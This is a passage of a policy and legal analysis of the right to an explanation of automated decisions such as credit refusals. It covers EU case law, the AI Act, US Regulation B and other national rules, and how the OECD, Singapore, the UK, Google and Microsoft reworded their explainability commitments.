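In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The court compared the language versions of "meaningful", some of which stress usefulness and others importance, and treated these meanings as complementary. It reasoned that the information exists mainly so that a person can use her rights under Article 22 to express a view and contest the decision, which she cannot do properly without understanding the reasons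 for it. Recital 71 supported this reading, but the right comes from Article 15.

That result is close to what Goodman and Flaxman had predicted, and the reasoning is similar to Selbst and Powles's. Wachter and her co-authors had read the binding text carefully, but the court did not accept their view that Article 15 covers only general information about a system.

An organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. The organisation cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse. The court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt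 had proposed soon after arguing that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation.

The most important words in the ruling may be "actually applied", which require the explanation to be faithful to how the decision was made. The equal weighting that Dun & Bradstreet described could not account for CK's refusal. If the Vienna court confirms that the real assessment gave a different result, the company has to explain the difference.

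The court rejected Austria's rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that believes an explanation contains a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. It could still decide that CK may not see Dun & Bradstreet's formula. Loomis had no comparable procedure in Wisconsin, where the judges accepted that the formula in his case was secret without examining it.

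German authorities have fined companies for failing to explain automated refusals, before and after this ruling. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software turned down a credit card application from a man with a high regular income and a good credit score. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring. Hamburg's authority fined another financial company €492,000 in 2025 over similar failures. Before the ruling, according to Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026), a Dutch appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court had required only the weights a system uses across all cases. After the 2025 ruling, it is hard to see how those weights alone would be enough.

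### The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

The GDPR right still applies only to automated decisions, even after the SCHUFA ruling broadened what counts as one. A loan officer who weighs a model's recommendation against other evidence, and often departs from it, is probably making the decision personally.

For consumer loans, Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive mostly removes this difficulty. Whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask for a review. These rights have applied since 20 November 2026 through national laws implementing the directive. They do not cover mortgages or loans above €100,000. CK would probably have gained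 nothing from them, since a mobile phone contract is not normally a credit agreement.

The AI Act of 2024 covers many more decisions. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, access to education, public benefits and credit scoring. Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer of one of these systems for an explanation if the deployer relied on its output for a decision that significantly affects her and that she believes harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision need not be fully automated, so a rejected job applicant can ask even if a manager made the final choice.

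Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore displaces it for credit scoring, which seems right for loans the directive covers. Article 86 matters more for decisions on jobs, schooling or benefits in which a human plays a real part.

Article 13 of the Act requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output, and to supply instructions describing the system's capabilities and limits. Where applicable, the instructions must cover any features that help explain the output. An affected person has no claim under Article 13, but the deployer may need this information to answer a request for an explanation under Article 86.

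The EU has since postponed much of this. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the main duties for Annex III systems, including Article 13, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission first wanted the date to depend on when standards became available, but the Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on a fixed date.

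The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it kept the Act's general starting date and has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

In practice, hardly anyone may be able to use the Article 86 right yet, partly because Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, has been postponed. A rejected job applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, so Article 6 isn't needed to identify the systems it covers. But Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system reaches the market before the new date, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) treats 2 December 2027 as the cut-off for Annex III systems, and any system an employer is using in December 2026 reached the market before then.

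A job applicant rejected this month appears to have a right under Article 86 that she cannot enforce against the employer. No court has tested that reading, and Article 111(2) is imprecise in referring to the date when "Chapter III" applies, because parts of that chapter started earlier. For systems intended for public authorities, the Act sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. Legislators did not change the wording of Article 86, but they seem to have delayed most of its effect by changing the dates around it.

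### Binding rules elsewhere

American lenders have worked under a more specific duty for half a century. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the principal reasons, whether a person or a computer made the decision. One method in the official commentary on Regulation B, for lenders that use scoring systems, is to identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average. Lenders were using this basic form of feature attribution long before researchers gave it that name. For the applicant in the earlier example, whose refusal came from a simple sum, it would put the missed payment first, then income, then time in her job.

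The reasons a lender gives an applicant must describe factors it actually considered, even if she would not see how they relate to repaying a loan. The reasons can be very brief. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant's was too short.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, applied them to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it rejected the argument that a lender may omit specific reasons because its algorithm is too complex to understand. In 2023 it added that lenders cannot choose the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form if that reason is inaccurate or too vague. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably not be specific enough. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and can change its guidance again,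 but withdrawing a circular does not remove the duty to give specific reasons, because that duty is in the statute and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpret.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, binds most federal departments but not private lenders. Departments rate the likely impact of a system from I to IV. At level I, general explanations on a website can be enough. At level II, a person who is denied a benefit or service can ask for an explanation, and at levels III and IV the department must send one with the refusal. The government has revised the directive several times since language models became popular and has kept the duty to explain. A 2023 revision expanded it to cover the system's role, the data and criteria it used, and a justification of the decision, including the principal factors.

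The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically on more grounds than before, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about such decisions and let them comment, get a human to intervene and contest the outcome. People also keep the right to meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet ruling but do not have to follow it, so they could come to require less under the same wording than EU courts do.

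Businesses must comply with California's rules on automated decision-making technology from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans, where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A person can ask how the system used her information to produce its output and how the business used that output in its decision, though the business need not reveal trade secrets. The state's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial law, so the new right may help a job applicant more than a borrower.

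The amount of human involvement matters a great deal under some of these laws and not at all under others, for example when a model recommends refusal and a human official makes the final decision.

| Rule | Does the person have a right to an explanation? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Only if the official draws strongly on the recommendation |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Yes, for the loans it covers |
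| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for uses in Annex III, once it applies to the system |
| US Regulation B | Yes, for any refusal of credit |
| Canada's directive | Yes, for federal administrative decisions |
| UK rules from 2026 | Only if the official has no meaningful involvement |
| California's rules from 2027 | Only if the model substantially replaces the official's judgement |

Where the right depends on how much a human was involved in the decision, an employer or lender can avoid it by adding a reviewer. If the reviewer has the time and authority to disagree, the person affected gets a meaningful human review in return. If the reviewer approves everything, the right should still apply, but the person affected would have trouble proving this from outside the organization.

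### Whether the explanations are any use

Górski argues that technical explanations can satisfy the law and still be worthless to consumers, and calls the result "regulatory fiction". In earlier research, Górski and a colleague showed lawyers passages of text in which software had highlighted the words that most affected a classification. The lawyers were used to facts and chains of argument, and were unsure what to do with the highlights. Górski also cites research that found banks use explanations mainly to improve their own models.

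Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions as judges do. A judge gives the facts, the relevant law and the reasoning that connects them, but isn't expected to describe the brain activity behind her decision. A Polish judge who relies on an expert cannot simply write that the expert decided the matter, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit agency should have to meet the same standard.

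In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya, Marco Huber and colleagues examined what several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability, require of an explanation. They found that each area has different requirements and that existing explanation methods do not fully satisfy any of them. The methods fell short mainly on correctness and on estimating how far an explanation can be trusted, problems that simpler language would not fix.

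The Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which Górski does not discuss, answers part of the first complaint. Under it, a lender that sends an applicant a list of weights she cannot understand has not complied with the GDPR. If companies send such lists anyway, the problem is enforcement more than the legal standard.

A justification can also hide the real reason for a decision. A lender could reject an applicant because its model had inferred her ethnicity from her address, then write a persuasive letter about her missed payment. An appeal court can check whether a judge's published reasons support the judgment, however the judge actually reached it. A refused borrower usually has no such appeal, and if she suspects discrimination, she needs to know which factors affected the result. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, with logical rules to guard against false statements.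 Those rules would need to check the letter against the actual decision as well as the lender's policy.

Górski is still right that a true list of factors can leave out something important. "Length of residence" may be the real reason for a refusal, but the applicant may have no idea why a lender would care about it. The best explanation would include the facts that changed the outcome and the lender's reasons for thinking they should count. The Canadian directive comes closest to requiring both.

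### When the lender did not build the model

None of these rules makes an exception for language models. Suppose the lender rents one from a large developer, gives it each applicant's letter along with the lending policy, and follows almost every recommendation. Under the GDPR, the lender must explain the decision to the applicant. A developer that only processes the letters on the lender's instructions has no separate duty to answer the applicant. But a credit agency that used a language model to produce scores and sold them to lenders would be in SCHUFA's position.

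The lender must therefore explain a process it cannot inspect, which is the problem the SCHUFA ruling was meant to solve. The court has ruled out complexity as an excuse. The lender can truthfully tell the applicant what it put into the model and what the policy required, but it cannot assume that the model followed the policy. If it passes on reasons written by the model, it also needs evidence that those reasons produced the result.

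Repeating the request with changed facts is the most promising way to meet the European standard, because the court itself mentioned this kind of information. In the earlier example, the lender could tell the applicant that the model recommended approval in 20 of 100 runs, and in 70 of 100 when the missed payment was removed. This answer is concise and comes from the system that refused her. But she might reasonably ask for another run, and no court has yet decided whether such odds count as an explanation of a single refusal.

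American law may be harder to satisfy. Regulation B requires a lender to give the principal reasons for its decision, and a lender that tests only the facts it thought of could miss the one that most affected the outcome. If it cannot identify the real reasons with some confidence, it cannot send a lawful notice. The compromise, in which the model extracts the figures and a formula decides, would avoid most of the difficulty under both legal systems.

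The AI Act will eventually put some pressure on developers. Under Article 25, a lender that uses a general-purpose system for credit scoring can become the legal provider of a high-risk system and take on the documentation duties that a developer would otherwise have. The original developer must then cooperate and supply the necessary information, and the 2026 regulation adds fines for failing to do so. But this duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A lender that ignored such a term would still have to explain its refusals, but Article 25 would give it no right to the developer's help.

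## How governments reworded their principles

Several governments reworded their voluntary principles after language models came into general use. This didn't change anyone's legal rights, but the wording matters because legislators and officials copy it. The OECD (2024) reported that the AI Act and a Council of Europe convention had adopted its definition of an AI system, and that Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye had drawn on its AI principles in their national strategies.

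### The OECD's principle on explainability

The OECD's member countries adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in May 2019 and have since amended it twice. They changed its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and its principles on 3 May 2024. Principle 1.3, on transparency and explainability, applies to "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in a system's life, so it covers both the firm that develops a lending model and the lender that uses it.

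In both versions, AI actors should give people meaningful information that suits the context and reflects what is technically possible. The principle lists four purposes for this information.

| Purpose | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding | Of AI systems | Of AI systems, including their capabilities and limitations |
| Awareness | That people are interacting with an AI system, including at work | Unchanged |
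| Understanding, for people affected | Enough to understand the outcome | "Where feasible and useful", plain information on the sources of data or input, factors, processes and/or logic behind the output |
| Challenge, for people adversely affected | Plain information on the factors and the logic behind the outcome | Information that enables them to challenge the output |

Under the OECD's 2019 text, a lender that refused an applicant should have given her plain information about the factors and logic behind the refusal so that she could challenge it. Under the 2024 text, the lender should give her this information where feasible and useful, to help her understand the output. If she wants to challenge the output, the lender should give her information that enables her to do so, but the OECD no longer specifies what that information is.

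Some people gain from the new text. The old text offered plain information only to people a system had harmed, while the new one says anyone affected should get it, including a borrower who wants to know why her interest rate is so high. The information should now also include the sources of the data, which would help an applicant whose lender had relied on an out-of-date credit file.

Two small changes of wording could reduce what a rejected loan applicant gets under the OECD principles. The 2019 text joined the factors and the logic with "and", whereas the 2024 list ends in "and/or", so a lender could argue that naming its data sources is enough. The OECD also replaced "outcome" with "output". If a loan officer makes the final decision after reading a model's recommendation, the recommendation is the output, and the refusal, which the applicant wants to overturn, is arguably the outcome.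 The drafters may only have wanted to match the revised definition of an AI system, which refers to outputs.

### Was the condition new?

The OECD had qualified its explainability principle before it added "where feasible and useful", a phrase that looks like a concession to language models. The 2019 text limited the whole principle to what was "consistent with the state of art", so a lender could have argued from the start that nobody knew how to explain its model.

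The OECD had also published a looser reading of the principle well before ChatGPT, in *Examples of AI National Policies* (2020), a background report for the G20 group of large economies. The report said organisations should provide the factors and logic "to the extent practicable". It warned that requiring explanations could make some systems less accurate, harm privacy or security, and cost small firms disproportionately more. It also let organisations choose what to provide, such as the main factors, the data, the logic, or the reason two similar-looking cases had ended differently, which is close to the "and/or" wording of 2024.

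The OECD's 2020 report used the words "feasible or useful" when explaining why transparency does not generally require a company to publish its source code or datasets, which may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. In 2024, nearly the same phrase became a condition on disclosing the factors and logic behind an outcome, the information a refused applicant would most want.

In the condition "feasible and useful", "useful" matters more. Researchers can test whether an explanation is feasible, and the answer may change as their techniques improve. The OECD did not specify who judges usefulness, and in practice the organisation that holds the information will usually judge first. Because an explanation must meet both conditions, a lender that could easily explain a refusal might still withhold the explanation on the grounds that it would not be useful. An explanation of a formula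 with three inputs should pass both tests, but a lender using a language model could argue that the results of a hundred repeated runs would only confuse the applicant.

### The reason the OECD gave

The 2019 text required a review within five years, and the OECD's secretariat and expert committee completed it in April 2024. On Principle 1.3, the OECD concluded that the text remained relevant but "could benefit from some clarifications" about what organisations should tell the public, people affected by a system, and people harmed by its outputs. That conclusion explains the more detailed list, but not the condition or why the OECD moved the factors and logic out of the clause on challenge.

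The review gave fuller reasons for other amendments. For example, it linked a new passage on misinformation to the spread of convincing synthetic content, and a passage on shutting systems down to discussions about losing control of AI. It did not mention language models in its pages on explainability. It said explainability was complex to put into practice and described transparency as including, "in some cases", an explanation of the decision-making logic, so it already treated such explanations as occasional. It also placed a right to explanation in Article 22 of the GDPR, which does not contain those words. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* (2024), a blog post announcing the changes, said the new text emphasised transparency, among other things, but did not discuss the condition either.

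Governments most likely added the condition because they had revised their definition of an AI system six months earlier. The 2019 definition covered systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The new one added "content" to make clear that it included generative AI, and the same word then appeared in Principle 1.3. Without some limit, an organisation would have had to provide the factors and logic behind every paragraph a chatbot wrote. A condition makes sense for content, but the drafters applied it to everything when they could have kept the old duty for decisions about people.

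Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, described the main change backwards. They wrote that the plain information now relates to challenging outcomes rather than understanding them, and that the terminology moved from "output" to "outcome". The two legal texts show the opposite on both points. Anyone relying on the analysis would think that people contesting a decision had gained this information, when it had in fact moved to another clause.

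The older wording survives in the AI principles that the G20 (2019) endorsed in June 2019. They included the OECD's principle 1.3 word for word, and the OECD's later revision did not amend them. A government that belongs to both groups has therefore supported both versions. China is in the G20 but had not signed up to the OECD's principles by the end of 2023, so it has supported only the older version, which gives people who challenge an AI system's outcome the factors and logic behind it.

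The OECD qualified its explainability commitment. A lender should still give plain information to an applicant it refuses, because she is affected by the system, but now only under a condition that the 2019 text did not contain.

There is a reasonable case that the OECD kept its commitment. The condition does not appear in the clause on challenges, which requires information that enables a challenge. If the applicant cannot contest her refusal without knowing the factors, the lender has to provide them whether or not it thinks them useful. On this reading, the OECD wrote down a limit that everyone already understood and left the applicant no worse off. But she would have to argue this to a lender with no legal obligation to listen, whereas in 2019 she could simply have pointed to the text. The 2020 report is good evidence that the OECD had always meant "practicable", but it contains no similar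 evidence for "useful".

### The EU guidelines and the recitals of the AI Act

In the EU, voluntary guidelines contributed to a binding law. A group of 52 AI experts appointed by the European Commission published a draft of the guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version on 8 April 2019, according to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

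The experts wrote that when an AI system significantly affects people's lives, they should be able to demand "a suitable explanation" of how it reaches its decisions. According to PANELFIT, an EU research project that reproduces the passage, the experts also said the explanation should be timely and suit the recipient's knowledge, whether that person is a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. Organisations should also be able to explain how far the system influences their decisions, why they designed it as they did, and why they use it.

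The same guidelines, published more than three years before ChatGPT, made an exception for what the experts called black boxes, models whose outputs cannot always be explained. Instead of explaining each decision, an organisation might need to offer other measures, such as records that let someone trace what the system did, audits, and open communication about its capabilities. How much explanation people needed would depend on the context and on how serious a mistake would be.

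Recital 27, an introductory paragraph of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, lists the seven principles from the experts' guidelines. It defines transparency as developing and using systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability". People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, deployers should be told about its capabilities and limitations, and affected persons should be told about their rights. The recital presents this as the meaning of the guidelines, but it leaves out both the possibility of demanding an explanation and any mention of the organisation's reasons for using the system.

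Legislators considered giving the principles more force. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed applying six of them, including transparency, to every AI system the Act would regulate, according to the National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summarizes that position as meaning that operators "should make every effort" to follow them. Parliament's definition of transparency was nearly the same as the one now in Recital 27, so it had already lost the demand for an explanation. The final law moved the principles to the recital, as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

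The European Union's AI Act still calls for explanations, so *replaced* is the wrong label. Recital 27 alone would have justified that label, since a refused applicant who could once ask for an explanation would now get only a notice of her rights. But under Recital 171, near the end of the Act's introduction, affected persons should have a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation that helps them exercise their other rights. Article 86 makes this right binding on much the same conditions.

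The experts' test was whether a system had a significant impact on someone's life. The recital keeps that test but qualifies the commitment with several others, including that the system must be on the Act's list. Motor insurance is not on the list, so a courier who lost her car insurance because of a model's score would have to rely on data protection law, even if she then lost her job.

For people within its scope, Article 86 is a stronger commitment than the 2019 guidelines, so *kept* arguably understates the change. Under the guidelines, a lender could ignore an applicant who asked for a suitable explanation. Article 86 gives her a legal right to an explanation for the listed uses, although hardly anyone can enforce it yet. It also has no exception for black boxes, whereas the guidelines admitted that some explanations were impossible. But Article 86 covers only the rejected job applicant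 and not the courier, although the experts had written their sentence for both.

### Singapore's three frameworks

Singapore wrote a separate framework for each new kind of AI. Its Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) first published the *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018), which proposed that decisions made by or with the help of AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, so that the people affected would trust them. The first edition of the Model AI Governance Framework followed in January 2019. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, announced it in *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework* (2019), which promised decisions that were "explainable, transparent and fair to consumers".

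A second edition, published a year later, said organisations should ensure that their "decision-making process" is explainable, transparent and fair, according to Data Protection Report's *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). This differs from the earlier phrase, because an organisation can explain a process in general without explaining what happened to one customer, but the difference should not carry much weight, since the earlier phrase comes from an announcement and these are often loosely worded. The framework recognised that some models could not practicably be explained, and suggested that organisations could instead document whether such a model gives the same result when they repeat a test.

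In May 2024 Singapore published the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI. Its nine parts cover subjects such as data, security, incident reporting and the labelling of synthetic content, but none is about explaining outputs to the people they affect. The nearest equivalent is a proposal that developers disclose standard facts about each model, such as the data used, test results, known risks and intended uses, much as food companies list ingredients. The framework also discusses research on the inner workings of neural networks, but as a way for scientists to find the causes of bad behaviour.

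A framework for agentic AI followed in January 2026. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and can act through other software, for example by sending an email or making a payment. The framework has four parts: limiting risks in advance, making humans accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. Users should know what an agent can do, what data it can reach and whom to contact if it goes wrong. This information is useful to someone deciding whether to give an agent access to her bank account, but it doesn't explain why a bank's agent refused her a loan.

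For generative and agentic systems, Singapore replaced its commitment to explainability. The series kept its name, but the main form of openness became information about the model or agent.

The case that the commitment was kept is stronger for Singapore than for the other governments. Singapore issued the new frameworks as additions and did not withdraw the 2020 edition. A bank that uses a language model to decide on loans is still using AI in decision-making, so the old principle should still apply to it. Singapore has also signed up to the OECD's principles, including the clause on challenging outcomes. On paper, it is reasonable to say the commitment still holds for that bank. In practice, an engineer there would naturally turn to the framework named after the technology, which contains nothing about giving the applicant reasons.

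AI Verify, the testing software that Singapore's government released in 2022, could produce SHAP explanations for ordinary scoring models but could not initially test generative ones. The authorities therefore had no tool for applying their earlier explainability commitment to generative models, which may be part of the reason they asked generative AI companies for something other than explanations.

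### The House of Lords and the British government

A committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, made the strictest proposal of the period. In *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, published in April 2018, the committee wrote that it was not acceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. The committee gave deep neural networks as an example of systems that might not yet be able to do this, and accepted that their use for some purposes might have to be delayed.

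Usually, as under the OECD's principle, a lender chooses its model first and then explains what it can. The Lords would have required the lender to choose a model it could explain, much as Cynthia Rudin argued a year later. Their rule would need no exception for language models, because a lender that could not explain one could not use it to refuse loans.

The government did not accept the rule. In its June 2018 reply, it warned that too much emphasis on transparency could deter people from using AI, and that transparency could be prohibitively difficult to achieve with deep learning. A milder form of the Lords' idea survived for a while. In a July 2022 policy paper, the government suggested that regulators might prohibit unexplainable decisions in some high-risk settings, such as a tribunal, where a person has a right to challenge the logic of an accusation.

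The UK white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* was published in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. One of its five principles is "appropriate transparency and explainability", where the appropriate amount of explanation depends on the risk and on what current technology can achieve. The government acknowledged that people cannot always understand how an AI system reaches its decisions, but thought this posed no substantial risk in most settings. Existing regulators were to apply the principles in their own fields, without a new law. In its review, the OECD said the white paper aligned directly with the OECD's own principles, and the resemblance is clear in the reference to current technology.

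Compared with the Lords' recommendation, this is a *replaced* commitment. The Lords recommended making explainability a condition for using a system at all, while the government now uses the same word to ask for a proportionate amount of information.

The weak point in that verdict is its starting date. A parliamentary committee can recommend a rule but cannot commit the government to it, and ministers rejected this one within two months. After their reply in 2018, British policy hardly changed, and the white paper even put explainability on an official list. *Principle 2 Appropriate Transparency and Explainability*, a guide from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, interprets the principle generously to mean that end users should understand how the system makes decisions, including its algorithmic logic. If regulators enforced that interpretation, an applicant might get much of what the Lords wanted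 for her, provided that "end users" includes people who never use the system themselves. But the recommendation was meant to keep lenders from using models that nobody can explain, and she still could not prevent that.

Later governments have not revived it. The Conservatives confirmed the five principles in February 2024 but declined to put them into law. Labour, which took office that July, promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models, few of whom are lenders. Under data protection law, a British loan applicant can still ask how a solely automated system decided her case, but the lender may use a system whose decisions are hard to explain.

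## How companies rewrote or removed the promise

A company can rewrite its principles quickly and without explaining why. The wording still matters to someone who is refused a loan, because when a lender rents a model, much of what it can explain depends on how the developer designed that model.

### Google's fourth principle

Google published seven AI principles on 7 June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The fourth, "Be accountable to people", committed Google to designing systems that provide "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal", and to keeping its technology under appropriate human direction and control. Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research, products and business decisions.

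The fourth principle leaves several things open. "People" could mean users, those affected by a system, or both. Google did not say what an explanation should cover, but the mention of appeal suggests a decision about someone. Requiring explanations to be "relevant" is weaker than requiring them to be faithful to how the system works, and Google would normally judge what was relevant. The promise was also about design, so a lender that bought a scoring system from Google could expect one capable of giving reasons, but applicants would still have depended on the lender to pass them on.

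The clause reappeared in Google's yearly reports, including the *AI Principles 2019 Progress Update* (2019), the *AI Principles 2020 Progress Update* (2020) and the *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). The 2021 report also gives good evidence that the principles affected business decisions about lending. A review committee at Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI to other organisations, decided against a creditworthiness product in 2019 and confirmed that decision in mid-2020. A second committee turned down many proposals for custom credit systems, and Google Cloud then paused all such work until it could reduce the risks.

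Google's stated reason for the decision was that a credit product could disadvantage people by gender or race, which would conflict with the second principle, on unfair bias. It did not mention explanations. The principle on unfair bias could therefore stop a product, but it is unclear whether the sentence about explanations ever did.

In 2021 a council of senior Google executives considered large language models. It decided that research could continue cautiously, but that Google should not launch any such model without a full review against its AI principles. On paper, the promise of explanations and appeal applied to language models before ChatGPT existed.

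### What "explanations" meant by 2023

Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* reprints the fourth principle in full. Google carried out more than 500 reviews against the principles in 2023, most of them about generative AI, and paid particular attention to areas such as finance, education and employment.

The report also lists three essential practices for generative AI, one of which is to communicate "simple, helpful explanations". Google broke this down into making clear when and how a product uses generative AI, showing people how to give feedback, and showing them how they stay in control. If a lender used a product that met these three requirements, a refused applicant might learn that AI had played a part, but not why it had counted against her. None of the requirements covers appeals.

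Google still pursued other kinds of explanation. It recommended putting explanations throughout a product, "not just at the moment of decision", which implies that some would still appear at that moment. Its researchers were also tracing models' behaviour back to particular training examples, which helped them find mislabelled data. This does explain a model, but it is useful mainly to engineers.

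Google had therefore replaced the commitment for generative products without changing its wording. Two of the three new requirements covered feedback and control, which the fourth principle already promised separately. With "explanations" redefined this way, Google could delete the word and lose little except the third requirement, a notice that a product uses AI.

### The text of February 2025

Google deleted the promise in February 2025, when it rewrote all of its *AI Principles* under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The table compares the 2018 text with the new version.

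| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | "Appropriate opportunities for feedback" | "Feedback mechanisms" |
| Explanations | "Relevant explanations" | Nothing |
| Appeal | "Appeal" | Nothing |
| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| Bias | Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, especially over characteristics such as race or income | "Avoid unfair bias" |
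| Privacy | Notice and consent, privacy safeguards, transparency and control over data | "Promoting privacy and security" |
| Weapons and surveillance | A list of applications Google would not pursue | No list |

Feedback and human control both came from the fourth principle, and the 2025 version combines them in a single bullet point. Whoever wrote that bullet point probably worked from the old principle, so explanations and appeal are unlikely to have been dropped by accident.

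Google may have dropped the commitments to notice, consent, explanation and appeal simply to shorten the text. It cut the list of characteristics from the bias clause and most of the detail from the privacy clause. But it also added a commitment to respect intellectual property, so space was not the only consideration. An individual can ask a company for any of the four things that were dropped, while the surviving commitments to testing, monitoring and oversight describe work that a company does on its own.

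Google kept its commitment to feedback but changed its purpose. In 2018 it listed feedback as a way of being accountable to people. In 2025 it listed feedback as one of the ways it would align its work with "user goals, social responsibility", international law and human rights. An applicant refused with the help of an AI system is usually not its user, so "user goals" may not include the applicant's.

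### Google's reasons, and what the press noticed

Google's *Responsible AI*, a blog post of 4 February 2025 by James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, gives reasons for the update as a whole but does not mention explanations or appeal. It says that AI has become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, that governments and standards bodies have published common frameworks companies can look to, and that democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI.

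The first reason could explain why Google deleted the clause, since most of what a chatbot writes is not a decision anyone could appeal. But Google could have limited the clause to decisions about people, as Microsoft had done in its internal rules three years earlier.

The Washington Post and Wired both put weapons and surveillance in their headlines, which was natural given the protests that had led to the principles. The removal of explanations and appeal seems to have drawn almost no comment, although the old wording was easy to find because 9to5Google (2018), a technology news site, had reprinted it on the day it appeared. Google therefore faced little pressure to give a reason for that change.

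### Removed from one document, replaced in another

A more generous reading of the deletion is that Google moved the commitment to a more technical document. The second reason in the blog post, that common frameworks now exist, supports this reading. Google now bases its yearly report on a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and that framework lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published in the same month as the new principles, includes "lack of explainability" in its list of risks.

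Under the heading "Explainability", Google's report defines the idea as helping people understand how an AI application operates, but its example is a disclaimer telling users that AI-generated output may contain mistakes and that they should check it. Google has written guidelines for its teams on such notices.

A disclaimer of this kind gives users an accurate general description of the product and prompts them to verify its answers. But the same disclaimer appears beside correct and incorrect answers, so it cannot explain any particular answer.

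Google removed explainability from its principles and replaced it in its progress report. "Removed" better describes what happened to the commitment as a whole, because the principles state what Google commits to do, while the report mostly describes what it has done. The replacement was gone a year later, and Google's *Progress Report* (2026) has no section on explainability. It describes documents published with each model, and joint research with the UK's AI Security Institute on monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

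None of this proves that any product changed in February 2025. Google had sold explanation tools to cloud customers since 2019, and deleting the sentence did not withdraw them or change Google's duties under European data protection law. The clause had been in place for more than six and a half years, but that does not prove that anyone received an explanation or won an appeal because of it. The only certain effect of the deletion is that customers and employees can no longer quote the promise back to Google.

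### Microsoft kept the sentence

Transparency has been one of Microsoft's six AI principles since 2018. On its *Principles and approach* web page, the company summarizes the principle as "AI systems should be understandable," followed by a question about how to ensure that people correctly understand what a system can do.

The sentence is so short that almost any activity could satisfy it. It does not name an audience or mention decisions, and the question below it is about capabilities. An applicant could understand that a model predicts missed payments without knowing why it turned her down.

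Microsoft set out more specific duties for its product teams in its Responsible AI Standard. In a post announcing the second version, Microsoft (2022) said it wanted to go beyond the high-level principles that had dominated the field. The Standard (Microsoft, 2022), released that June, splits transparency into three goals.

| Goal | Who should benefit | What the team must do |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | People who use a system's output to make decisions, and people subject to those decisions | Design the system so that both groups can interpret its behaviour, and test whether they can |
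| Communication | Customers choosing a system or building on it | Publish its capabilities, intended uses, limitations and accuracy |
| Disclosure | People who deal with a system or see what it produces | Tell them that AI is involved, and label realistic synthetic content |

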